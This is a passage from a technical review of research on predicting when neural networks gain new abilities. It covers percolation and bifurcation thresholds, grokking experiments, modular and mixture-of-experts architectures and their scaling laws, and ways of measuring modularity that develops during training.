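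P = c × s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅

Suppose every part works 95% of the time but nothing connects them, so c is 0. Multiplying the parts' success rates would predict a score of 77%, but the ability would be absent. If c then rose to 0.5, the score would reach 39%, and at 0.9 it would reach 70%, with no change in any part. Testing the parts separately would not predict this jump, but a measure of how they work together, such as synergy, might.

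The diffusion experiments include a related failure. Okawa and colleagues chose a different set of four training combinations, in which one value in the instructions appeared only with small triangles. The model then drew triangles when instructed to draw circles. Fine-tuning on a missing combination did not fix this, and sometimes overwrote concepts the model already had. The model had seen every value of every concept, but it hadn't learned to vary the concepts separately. The parts themselves may have been faulty, so this is not a clean case of working parts without connections.

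Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, predict that abilities appear more gradually, without assuming that errors are independent. They assume that each piece of text requires a random set of skills, and that mistakes on comprehension questions track the excess loss, which is the loss above the minimum any model can reach. Under these assumptions, they prove that once the excess loss falls to a fifth of its earlier value, a model handles combinations of five skills at least as well as it previously handled single skills.

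Arora and Goyal estimate that ten times the parameters and data roughly halves the excess loss. Five-skill combinations would then need at most about 200 times the parameters and data. The product rule gives much the same answer when errors are small, since cutting the error on each part from 10% to 2% gives a five-part success rate of about 90%. Neither result requires a sudden jump, and they prefer the term "slow emergence".

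### Links that join into a whole

Percolation theory, a branch of physics and mathematics, studies how scattered links join into one large cluster. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) used it to predict when a transformer learns which words can go together. They invented a language with 900 entities, such as "man" or "telephone", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall", which they divided into ten classes. The training text showed only some of the valid pairs.

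A network can infer pairs of words and properties that are missing from its training data by following links through the pairs it was trained on. If the training data pairs "man" and "lawyer" with the same property, the network can predict that other properties of "man" also suit "lawyer". This works only for words connected by a chain of links.

Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties, and p the chance that the training text has linked any given pair. An entity then has about pK properties, and each of these leads to about pE entities. One entity therefore leads to about p²EK others. If that number is below 1, chains soon die out. If it is above 1, they keep growing until one cluster takes in a sizeable share of the graph. The threshold is

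p_c ≈ 1/√(EK)

For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is about 4,000 links among 16.2 million possible pairs. Splitting the words into equal classes doesn't change that total. The formula assumes that links fall at random, but in ordinary text a few words go with almost everything, and these hubs lower the threshold.

With four times as many properties, the network needs twice as many links. New text adds links as training goes on, so Lubana and colleagues predicted that the transition would take twice as long to appear. More generally, they predicted that the training time before the transition would grow in proportion to √K, where K is the number of properties.

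The transformers first learned grammar, in about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps they learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. They learned descriptive properties last, after roughly 10,000 steps. Their score on these properties then rose to 30–35%, above the 15–20% they could have reached by memorising pairs. When the researchers changed the number of properties, K, the time of this last transition scaled as √K, as predicted.

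The prediction failed for unscrambling sentences, a task that depends on this knowledge. For sentences about descriptive properties, the ability appeared at a time proportional to K^1.5. With four times as many properties, knowledge of valid pairs would take twice as long to appear, and unscrambling eight times as long. When the number of entities doubled, the exponent for unscrambling rose to nearly 2, while the exponent for valid pairs stayed at 0.5. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this.

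The theory predicted how the transition to learning a general structure shifts, but not how the transition shifts for the narrower ability that needs that structure, which is usually what forecasters want to know. It also doesn't predict the training step at which either transition happens, because nobody knows how many times a network must see a pair before the pair counts as a link.

### A tipping point in the network's internal states

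*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) derives the threshold from the network's internal states instead of from the task. The theory uses a probe, a small statistical model fitted to these states without affecting the network. The probe describes the states as clusters around K movable centres (K now counts centres, not properties). Its precision, β, is the inverse of the variance it allows around each centre.

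At low precision, all the centres sit together at the average state. Whether they stay there depends, for each direction in which the states vary, on the sign of

(β/K) × (1 − β × variance)

If this is positive, a centre that drifts in that direction returns to the average. If it is negative, the centres move apart. The sign changes first in the direction of greatest variance, at a critical precision of

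β_c = 1/λ_max(Cov z)

where z is the internal state and λ_max(Cov z) is its greatest variance in any direction. If that variance is 4, β_c is 0.25. Such a split of one stable state into several is called a bifurcation. The theory's control parameter is the ratio β/β_c, and Yang treats the moment it passes 1 as the emergence of a concept. Computing the ratio takes no labels and no test questions.

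The cleanest experiments were on grokking. Yang trained small transformers on addition modulo 97, with three seeds for each set-up. Weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks a network's weights, varied between set-ups:

| Weight decay | Share of problems used for training | Average step at which the ratio passed 1 | Average step at which test accuracy jumped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 37 | 8,900 |
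| 0.3 | 30% | 36 | 38,150 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 54 | 1,250 |
| 0 | 30% | 36 | No jump in 50,000 steps |

The crossing came thousands of steps before the jump in most of these runs, but it did not predict when the jump would come or whether it would happen at all. It came at almost the same step in networks that generalised after 8,900 steps, networks that took 38,150 steps and networks that never generalised. The set-up with the latest crossing had the earliest jump. Without weight decay, the ratio ended higher than in any run that generalised.

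According to Yang, the crossing only makes the old state unstable, and weight decay then determines how long the network takes to leave it. Across six levels of weight decay, the wait was roughly proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23, although this formula was off by about a quarter at one level. But researchers choose the weight decay, and the formula came from finished runs, so the forecast of timing depends little on the measurement inside the network.

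In language models, the threshold crossing cannot be observed. At one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the largest variance is about 380 times the average, so a newly attached probe starts beyond the threshold. Yang instead froze the model and trained sparse autoencoders on that layer. These separate networks represent internal states as combinations of a few features.

After 5% of training, Yang ranked an autoencoder's features by how consistently each responded to a single part of speech. By the end of training, the top tenth had an average consistency of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 for random tokens. The early ranking helps predict which features an autoencoder will end up with, but not when a language model will gain an ability.

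The ratio also gave early signals in image networks. When Yang changed how an image network was trained, the ratio departed from its normal course at the second pass through the data, about eight passes before a measure of accuracy did. One such change made the network worse and another made it better. Yang tested each change in only one run and chose the thresholds for a departure afterwards.

### From the data to the network

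The frequency of a skill, the number of parts in a task and the links between concepts are properties of the task or the training text. If these properties alone determined when an ability appears, we could predict it without looking inside the network. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text, which requires no measurements of a network.

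Using a structural measure to predict when an ability appears requires a further argument that the network's own state either changes the threshold or shows how close the network is to it. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, otherwise identical runs had different outcomes, which is good evidence that the state matters.

The formula of Minniti and colleagues can represent this difference because κ_q(I) depends on what a network has already learned. But computing κ_q(I) directly requires knowing which change to the parameters would build the missing skill, and nobody knows that before the skill exists. Minniti and colleagues extracted quanta from the checkpoints of a transformer that turned numerals into English number names, after it had learned to do so.

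Whether we can tell how close a network is to a threshold is a separate question. Lubana and colleagues tracked their transformers mainly by testing the output, such as whether sentences were grammatical. Those tests roughly predicted later improvements on narrower tasks, but they measure ability rather than structure. To make the prediction from structure, researchers would have to find the links of the concept graph inside the network and show that they join up before the score rises.

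In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), transformers gradually learned internal features while they still did badly on both training and test problems, then suddenly mastered the whole task. This offers some encouragement for the idea that a network's structure might decide when an ability appears. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) goes further, proposing that scaling behaviour follows from a structure that one could, in principle, derive from a network's weights.

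The most direct link so far between task and network is architecture. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts the quantization model to include expressive power, the range of computations an architecture can carry out, and argues that a more expressive architecture should scale better on the many discrete tasks that make up language. If so, the threshold at which a skill appears depends on the architecture as well as on how rare the skill is in the text, and designers know the architecture before training starts.

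## Architecture as a predictor before training

Architecture can be used to predict emergent abilities earlier than any other structural measure. It includes the number of layers (depth), the number of values a layer holds for each token (width), the type of attention, and any division into separate modules.

Architecture can rule out an ability or change the odds that a model will learn it, but it cannot predict which runs will succeed when they differ only in their seeds. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, for example, one-layer models never succeeded, and three-layer models could succeed but were not likely to.

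Built-in modules could matter more than depth or width, since in theory they can greatly reduce the data a network needs, but whether they do depends on the task. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) distinguishes modular tasks, which break down into subtasks, from modular models, whose architectures have identifiable parts. A model's parts may not correspond to its task's subtasks.

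### How modules change the amount of data needed

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, worked out how much data a network needs as its input gains dimensions (quantities that can vary independently). They started with a monolithic network, meaning one without separate modules. In their mathematical model, the correct output is a weighted sum of endlessly many random features of the input, but the network can adjust only the first p weights. With a single output and at least two more training examples than parameters, the average squared error on new inputs works out as

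error = c × (p + 1)^(−1/Ω^m) × (n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

Here m is the number of input dimensions, n is the number of training examples, c is the error from always answering zero, and Ω is a constant above 1. The middle factor is the penalty for the features the network cannot adjust. The last factor is the penalty for limited data, and it approaches 1 as n grows.

The exponent assumes that the number of free parameters in a task grows roughly as Ω^(2m), because a function must have a value everywhere in a space whose volume grows exponentially with its dimension m. Boopathy and colleagues fitted Ω = 1.57 to their experiments, so each extra dimension multiplies the number of free parameters by about 2.5. A five-dimensional task would have about 90 free parameters, and a ten-dimensional task over 8,000.

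In a modular task, the correct output is the sum of several functions, each of which depends on only b combinations of the inputs. If a network also consists of modules whose outputs add up, and each module receives only b combinations, then b replaces m in the formula. Using the fitted constants, 1,000 parameters (per module, in a modular network) and unlimited data, the formula gives:

| Dimensions the network or module must handle | Error |
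|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.07 |

A monolithic network with ten input dimensions has learned almost nothing, since its error is close to the 1.15 that results from always answering zero. A modular network whose modules each handle one dimension has almost no error, however many dimensions the full input has. In this model, the number of examples needed grows about exponentially with m for a monolithic network but does not depend on m for a modular one.

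The derivation treats a network as a linear function of its parameters, which real networks are not. Boopathy and colleagues therefore tested the formula on monolithic networks of nine shapes, trained to predict sums of sine waves with two to nine input dimensions. The formula matched most of the trends but underestimated the error when there was little data.

### The modules must match the task

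The modular result requires each module to receive the right combinations of inputs. Ordinary training often fails to find them, so Boopathy and colleagues devised a learning rule that sets each module's input beforehand:

1. Give the module a random projection, a set of weights that reduces the whole input to a few numbers.
2. Take a batch of training examples and calculate how similar each pair looks through that projection. Put the results in a table, K.
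3. Calculate yᵀK⁻¹y, where y is the list of correct outputs. This is the squared size of the smallest weights that would fit the batch exactly. It tends to be low when examples that look alike have similar outputs.
4. Adjust the projection to lower that number, and repeat with new batches.

Each module gets its own random start, and the whole network then trains in the usual way.

They compared this with a monolithic network and with a modular network that started from random projections. One test was a harder version of the sine-wave task, in which each part depended on the distance between the input and some fixed point. Another was to name the contents of six small photographs joined into one input, in combinations missing from the training data.

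| Network | Error on the harder sine-wave task | Accuracy per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 1.30 | 42.6% |
| Modular, random start | 0.56 | 45.3% |
| Modular, with the learning rule | 0.39 | 49.9% |

On the original sine-wave task, the modular network with randomly initialized module inputs did worse than the monolithic network, while the one initialized with the learning rule did best. The two modular networks had the same modules and differed only in this initialization, so a forecast based on the number of modules would have been wrong about one of them.

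After the rule was applied, the modules' projections lined up with the true parts of the sine-wave task. On the photographs, each module responded mainly to one picture.

But Boopathy and colleagues knew what the parts of each task were. They chose a similarity measure to suit each task, and they gave all the photograph modules identical weights because every part of that task was the same. Nobody has a comparable description of the parts of language. Even with the learning rule, the amount of data needed still grew with the number of dimensions, and they attribute this to the difficulty of training modular networks. Their theory and experiments concern error and data requirements, and they did not try to predict a jump in ability.

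### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models have built-in modules. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa et al., 2025) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 as examples. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, each layer has an attention stage followed by a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with a router and many feed-forward networks, called experts. The router scores all the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

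The size of a mixture-of-experts model can be measured by its total parameters, which include every expert, or by its active parameters, which are the ones it uses on a given token. Training compute is about 6 × active parameters × tokens, so developers can add experts with little extra compute.

The router learns which tokens to send to each expert, and developers usually add a penalty or correction that spreads the work evenly. Nobody assigns an expert a subject. The experts therefore need not correspond to the parts of any task, and Boopathy and colleagues' result depended on that correspondence.

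The size of the experts affects what they can combine. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) gives the example of a model that must handle three topics in three languages. If it uses one expert at a time, it needs nine, one for each combination. If it can use two smaller ones together, it needs only six, one for each topic and one for each language.

### Scaling laws with a term for the experts

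The Chinchilla formula has a single parameter count, N, so it cannot describe a mixture-of-experts model, which has both a total count and a smaller count used for each token. Since 2024, researchers have extended the formula to include the design of the experts. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) introduced a term for how finely a model divides its experts, using more than 100 runs with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) added sparsity, the share of experts that a token does not use. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) combined five factors, including the share of active experts that process every token.

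Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a formula with both sparsity and expert size:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ × G^η) + e

N is now the total number of parameters, and D is still the number of training tokens. S is the share of parameters that a token does not use. G is the width of the feed-forward network in an equivalent dense model divided by the width of one expert, so at G = 4 each expert is a quarter as wide. The fitted values are:

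| Term | Coefficient | Exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Size | a = 8.462 | α = 0.1048 |
| Data | b = 88.32 | β = 0.2070 |
| Sparsity | c = 0.1828 | λ = 0.1249 |
| Interaction | j = 0.7123 | δ = 0.5567, γ = 0.1702, η = 0.9513 |
| Constant | e = 0.3129 | |

For models with 1 billion active parameters, 20 billion training tokens and G = 4, which all take the same training compute, the arithmetic gives:

| Sparsity | Total parameters | Predicted loss |
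|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 billion | 2.07 |
| 90% | 10 billion | 1.98 |
| 95% | 20 billion | 1.95 |
| 98% | 50 billion | 1.93 |

These losses are not comparable with those from the Chinchilla formula, because the two come from different training text. Smaller experts help most in sparse models. Going from G = 1 to G = 4 lowers the predicted loss by 0.07 at 98% sparsity but by only 0.02 at 50%.

Sarkar and colleagues tested the formula on the models with the most active parameters, which they had left out of the fit. The typical error was about 0.008, so these design choices help predict loss. The formula is less reliable about the effect of each choice. It predicts that loss keeps falling as experts get smaller, but in the actual runs loss fell only until G = 4, then flattened or rose slightly at G = 8. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) also found that an intermediate expert size works best.

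A reader also can't treat each term as a separate effect, because only two of the eleven fitted numbers, β and η, are well determined individually. The others can change together with little effect on the fit. Abnar and colleagues used the same formula without G and defined sparsity slightly differently. They got a λ of −0.17, so their sparsity term falls as models become sparser, whereas in the newer fit it rises. Both fits still predict that sparser models have a lower loss for the same compute. Abnar and colleagues' fit explained 99% of the variation in loss among the models it was fitted to, but only 68% among models with 98% sparsity, which they had left out.

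These formulas also cover only part of an architecture. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) points out that most studies keep attention and the dense layers fixed while varying the experts. According to *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the best split of computation between experts and attention changes with the compute budget, and changes faster in less sparse models. A law fitted to models with one fixed split may therefore predict poorly at a larger scale.

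### Lower loss without better reasoning

All of these laws predict loss as a smooth function, so a forecaster cannot use them to locate a jump in ability without also knowing how loss relates to ability. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that architecture had little effect on how loss on general text relates to loss on test answers, but they did not compare mixture-of-experts models with different sparsity, and sparsity makes a considerable difference for some abilities.

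Nakamura and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active, on the same 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, training loss kept falling, and scores rose on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K rose at first and then fell. Among models with the same training loss, those with more active experts did better at reasoning. The pattern was similar on two sets of programming problems.

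Further training by reinforcement learning and taking the most common of 128 answers to each question both raised scores overall, but neither removed the drop on GSM8K.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest two causes: a sparse model does less computation on each token, and each of its experts sees less of the training text. Because the amount of text was fixed, adding experts also reduced the number of tokens per total parameter, and reasoning was best when that number was around 20. With more text, the best design might be sparser. Changing the learning rate or the initial weights produced similar gaps between knowledge and reasoning, so factors other than sparsity can also change how loss relates to ability.

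Abnar and colleagues found a milder version of the effect. Among models with the same loss, sparsity made no difference to performance on most of their tests, but denser models were better at reading comprehension.

Sparsity therefore gives a forecast information that loss does not, and designers know a model's sparsity before training. In the models of Du and colleagues, GSM8K scores rose above chance at a loss of about 2.2. If models with the same loss differ in reasoning, that threshold may also depend on sparsity, but Nakamura and colleagues did not test this.

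### Design and data in 92 open models

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared 92 already-trained open models from many developers, ranging from 11 million to 110 billion parameters, rather than varying a few design choices within one recipe. It examined whether knowing more than a model's size and number of training tokens would help predict its scores on 12 popular tests.

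They recorded three kinds of features for each model:

- **Architecture:** depth, width, the number of attention heads, the type of attention, how the model encodes word order, and similar choices.
- **Data:** the number of tokens, and the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works, academic writing and English.
- **Generated text:** the kinds of text a model writes when given an empty prompt, which hint at what it was trained on.

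The researchers included the third kind, which is drawn from text the models generate, because few developers publish their training text. It is a reasonable stand-in, since the share of web-like text in what models generated correlated at 0.92 with the actual share in their training data. But only a trained model can supply this text, so the full method cannot predict abilities before training.

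To make predictions, they used XGBoost, a method that builds a series of decision trees. Each tree sorts models by questions such as whether more than a fifth of the training text was code, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They began with size and tokens, then repeatedly added whichever feature reduced the error most. For each test, they fitted the trees to two-thirds of the models and predicted the scores of the rest, rotating the groups. The average errors, in percentage points, included:

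| Test | Simple formula, size and tokens | Trees, size and tokens | Trees, all features | Gain from extra features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 9.60 | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
| HellaSwag | 4.29 | 3.93 | 3.18 | 19% |
| GSM8K | 11.03 | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 8.61 | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| MMLU, with five worked examples | 8.39 | 3.97 | 3.54 | 11% |
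| MathQA (Brier score × 100) | 3.89 | 2.83 | 2.75 | 3% |

The extra features helped on every test, with gains of 3% to 28%. On GSM8K, however, most of the improvement came from replacing the simple formula with trees, which reduced the error by 5 points. Adding the features reduced it by less than one more point.

The gains may be slightly too high because Liu and colleagues appear to have chosen the features using the same 92 models on which they reported the improvement. Closely related models, such as Pythia models of the same size trained with and without duplicate documents, could also be on both sides of a train-test split.

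The gains come from architecture and data together, but data seems to account for most of them. After model size and the number of training tokens, the share of code in the training data was one of the most influential features. Models trained on more than about 20–25% code did better at programming and worse on several language tests, and 15–25% gave a reasonable balance. Models that generated more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Liu and colleagues checked the findings about code and web text by training models with 460 million parameters on different data mixtures, and the results mostly agreed.

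Apart from features tied to size, such as width, architecture made little difference. The two choices that mattered in some cases were how a model encodes word order and how it rescales the values passing between layers. In a separate analysis that adjusted for size, tokens and publication bias, the largest effect of any design choice was about 3.4 percentage points, for grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share part of their computation. That analysis did not adjust for the quality of the training data. Because designs and data both change over time, some of an architecture's apparent benefit may come from the text developers were using when it was popular.

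The method also cannot forecast a jump in models larger than any in its data, because a tree gives all such models the same prediction. Liu and colleagues say they designed it to predict within the existing range.

The study also excluded mixture-of-experts models. All 92 of its models are dense transformers, so the small effect of architecture in its results is not evidence about built-in modularity. None of the recorded features would show whether any of these models developed modules during training.

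## Modularity that develops during training

A network can develop modules during training even if its designers built none into it. Some of its units may come to work mainly with one another, or mainly on one kind of task. Both the modules and the network's abilities can differ between otherwise identical training runs.

There are two main ways to measure modularity. One is to look for groups of units with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. The other is to test whether different tasks depend on different units.

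### Measuring connections

The best-known measure of modularity comes from the study of networks in general, such as networks of friends. Newman's Q, named after the physicist Mark Newman, takes a proposed division of a network into groups and compares the share of links inside the groups with the share that random linking would produce:

Q = Σᵢ (eᵢ − aᵢ²)

Here eᵢ is the share of all links inside group i, and aᵢ is the share of all link ends attached to units in group i. If link ends joined at random, both ends of a link would be in group i with probability aᵢ².

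Take two triangles joined by a single link. There are seven links, three of them inside each triangle, and each triangle has half of the link ends. Treating the triangles as the groups gives

Q = 2 × (3/7 − (1/2)²) = 5/14 ≈ 0.36

Q is 0 when all six units are in one group. It is 0.12 for a poor division that puts two corners of one triangle in one group and the other four units in the second. Because Q depends on the division as well as the network, researchers need a method for finding a good division.

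Q does not work directly on a simple layered network. Units in the same layer have no links to each other, so a group within one layer has no internal links and Q comes out negative. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, adapted it as follows:

1. Discard connections whose weights are close to zero.
2. In each layer, group the units that connect to similar units in the layers before and after.
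3. Draw new links between units, each as strong as the number of neighbours the two units share. Two units that both connect to the same three inputs and one output get a link of strength four.
4. Calculate Q on these new links.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) uses a different measure, the normalised cut or n-cut, which takes account of how strong each connection is. Groups can span several layers, so they can have internal connections. The strength of a connection is the size of its weight, ignoring the sign:

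n-cut = Σᵢ (strength of connections leaving group i) / (strength of all connections attached to units in group i)

The denominator counts an internal connection twice, once for each end. For the two triangles, the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or 0.29. A lower value means a more modular network. With four groups, the highest possible value is 4, which occurs when every connection leaves its group.

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is impractical for a large network, so the researchers used an approximation called spectral clustering. It gives each unit coordinates that place strongly connected units near each other, then groups nearby units.

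A network with many zero weights can have a low n-cut by chance. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and calculated the n-cut of each shuffled copy. A follow-up paper, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), uses 12 groups and 50 shuffles. It uses the term "absolute clusterability" for results based on the network's own n-cut and "relative clusterability" for the comparison with shuffled copies.

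### Clearer modules without better performance

Watanabe and colleagues compared Q with generalisation error, the error on data a network has not seen. They generated data from three small, unrelated networks, merged the data into one task, and trained a new network on it 300 times. Under most settings, runs with a higher Q had a lower error. The correlation reached −0.61, so Q accounted for about 37% of the variation in error.

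With slightly related inputs the correlation reached −0.72, but as the researchers made the three sets of inputs more dependent on each other, it weakened and eventually became slightly positive. On real statistics about Japanese municipalities, it was −0.03. Q tracked performance only when the task had separate parts, much as built-in modules help only when they match the task. The networks were also already trained, so the researchers could measure their error directly.

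The n-cut experiments show even less connection with performance. The researchers trained small image classifiers and pruned them, which means removing the weakest connections, until 90% were gone. They trained half of the networks with dropout, a method that randomly switches units off during training. There were ten networks of each kind:

| Images | Dropout | Average n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Networks below all their shuffled copies | Test accuracy |
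|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 | 98.4% |
| MNIST | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 | 97.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 | 89.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (varied photographs) | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 | 42.2% |

Dropout made the networks considerably more modular on all three sets of images, but accuracy fell slightly on two and rose slightly on the third. Within each combination of images and training method, n-cut and accuracy were roughly independent. Much of the fall in n-cut came from pruning alone, since n-cut was between 2.3 and 2.45 in untrained networks but about 2.0 in the pruned networks even after shuffling.

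Learning did contribute some of the modularity. When networks were trained on too many randomly labelled random images to learn the labels, the pruned networks were no more modular than their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 random images, networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more modular than their shuffled copies. Their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for networks that had learned to recognise clothing. The measure therefore did not distinguish memorising from generalising, and a forecaster of grokking needs to detect the change from one to the other.

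### Groups that form as accuracy rises

Measuring modularity throughout training gives a more direct test. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2021) did this for two image networks in *Understanding the Dynamics of DNNs Using Graph Modularity*, but they grouped images rather than units. For a given layer, they linked each test image to the few others that produced the most similar activity, then calculated Q using the images' true classes as the groups.

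Over the first 30 passes through the training data, Q rose almost in proportion to accuracy in the deep layers and barely changed in the shallow ones. A high Q here means that a layer separates the classes well, which is most of a classifier's task. Q is calculated from the same labels as accuracy and, in the deep layers, rose at the same time, so it was not an early sign of gains in accuracy.

In *Emergence and reconfiguration of modular structure for synaptic neural networks* (2023), Gu, Mattar and colleagues trained 120 small networks to recognise whether an input matched the one five steps earlier. After every ten passes through the training data, they ran each network on a sequence of 2,500 test inputs, cut the sequence into 50 windows, and grouped the units whose activity rose and fell together within each window.

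This let them measure flexibility as well as modularity. A unit's flexibility is the fraction of transitions between consecutive windows in which it changes group, and a network's flexibility is the average over its units. With 50 windows there are 49 transitions, so a unit that changes group seven times has a flexibility of 0.14.

Both measures rose as the networks learned. Flexibility's correlation with accuracy peaked earlier in training than modularity's did, and Gu and colleagues suggest that dynamic measures might be precursors of modular structure. But these correlations compare values from the same checkpoints, so the earlier peak does not show that flexibility can forecast accuracy. To show that, the researchers would need to predict accuracy at later checkpoints from flexibility at earlier ones.

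Some of their networks came closer to showing this. Accuracy stayed nearly constant for the first 200 passes, while flexibility rose steadily. But flexibility also rose steadily in networks whose accuracy rose within the first few passes and fell around the hundredth. Its rise therefore did not indicate when accuracy would improve, or even whether the next change would be an improvement.

The relationship between modularity and accuracy across networks also reversed. Early in training, the more modular networks were more accurate than others at the same stage, but later they were less accurate. The same happened with flexibility, so whether a high value of either measure was a good sign depended on how far training had progressed.

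### Specialised groups early in pretraining

Language models offer a harder test because they learn many tasks at once. Studies of function in transformers usually examine neurons, the hidden units of the feed-forward networks. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) scored neurons on 576 narrow functions of three types: telling two senses of a word apart, recognising true facts, and performing language tasks such as judging sentiment. The score measured how well a neuron's activity alone separated positive examples from negative ones.

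They then looked for "functional experts", groups that contained more of the top-scoring 1% of neurons for a type of function than chance would explain. They tested Switch Transformer, which has built-in experts, and T5, a dense transformer whose neurons they sorted into groups after training without changing the model. For the language tasks, 12% of T5's groups were functional experts, compared with 0.7% of random groups. Adding noise to about 3% of T5's groups, chosen by function, reduced its performance to chance.

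To find out when these groups form, they pretrained both models from scratch and repeated the analysis at successive checkpoints. The share of functional experts rose quickly and then stayed fairly level. They also ranked the groups by their score on each function and correlated each checkpoint's ranking with the next one's. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for groups, compared with about 75% for single neurons. They conclude that transformers form a coarse modular structure first, and that the functions of individual neurons stabilize later.

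Averages over many neurons are steadier than single neurons, but that does not explain the whole difference, because random groups settled more slowly than the functional ones. A more serious problem for forecasting is that T5's groups were chosen using its last checkpoint, which a forecaster would not have. This problem does not arise for Switch Transformer, because its experts exist from the start.

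Zhang and colleagues compared the timing of groups with that of neurons, not with the timing of jumps in ability. Even if the groups are necessary for later abilities, we cannot use a structure that changes little after 15% of training to predict whether an ability will appear at 30% or 90%.

### Tasks that share neurons

The most extensive evidence of modules in large language models comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested whether tasks that use the same network in the human brain also use the same neurons in a language model. They ran six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

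They identified the neurons that matter for each task with a method called attribution patching:

1. Take two nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 132 − 129 and 130 − 129.
2. Run the model on both and record the activation (the output value) of every neuron.
3. Calculate how much a small change in each neuron's activation would shift the model's preference between the two answers. This is the gradient.
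4. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the neuron's two activations.

A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the problems and influences the answer. The product approximates the effect of giving the neuron its activation from the other problem, which avoids the need to test millions of neurons one at a time.

For each task, Han and colleagues added up the scores over many pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons. They defined the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each task had 2,000 top neurons, two tasks would share about 457 neurons in the same domain and 117 in different domains. Random sets of that size would share only a few, so the domains are far from completely separate.

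To check that the neurons matter, they used ablation, which means disrupting part of a model and measuring what it can no longer do. They gave the model a problem from one task, but set the top neurons of another task to the activations they would have had on the problem's alternative version. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. The effect varied by domain:

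| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within domain | Accuracy loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

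The ablation result for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The separation also depends on counting only the most important neurons. With the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, overlap within domains was only 1.4 times the overlap between them.

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, and that alone could produce the pattern. Han and colleagues therefore tried to recover the four domains from the wording and meaning of the prompts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the best attempt scored 0.39, while grouping the tasks by their shared neurons scored 0.78.

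The researchers also tested the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, which has 124 million parameters. It did well on the language tasks but failed at reasoning, and its neurons showed only the split between language and everything else. When the researchers left out the language tasks, little separation remained. They conclude that the modular organisation depends on a model being able to do the tasks.

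This is a reasonable argument that the tasks themselves did not create the pattern. It is weak evidence about how modules relate to ability, partly because attribution patching can reveal little when a model cannot do a task. GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. For the six large models, Han and colleagues used only problems that the model got right in both versions, and only tasks where it did so at least 60% of the time. Under those rules, nobody could calculate the measure before the ability appeared.

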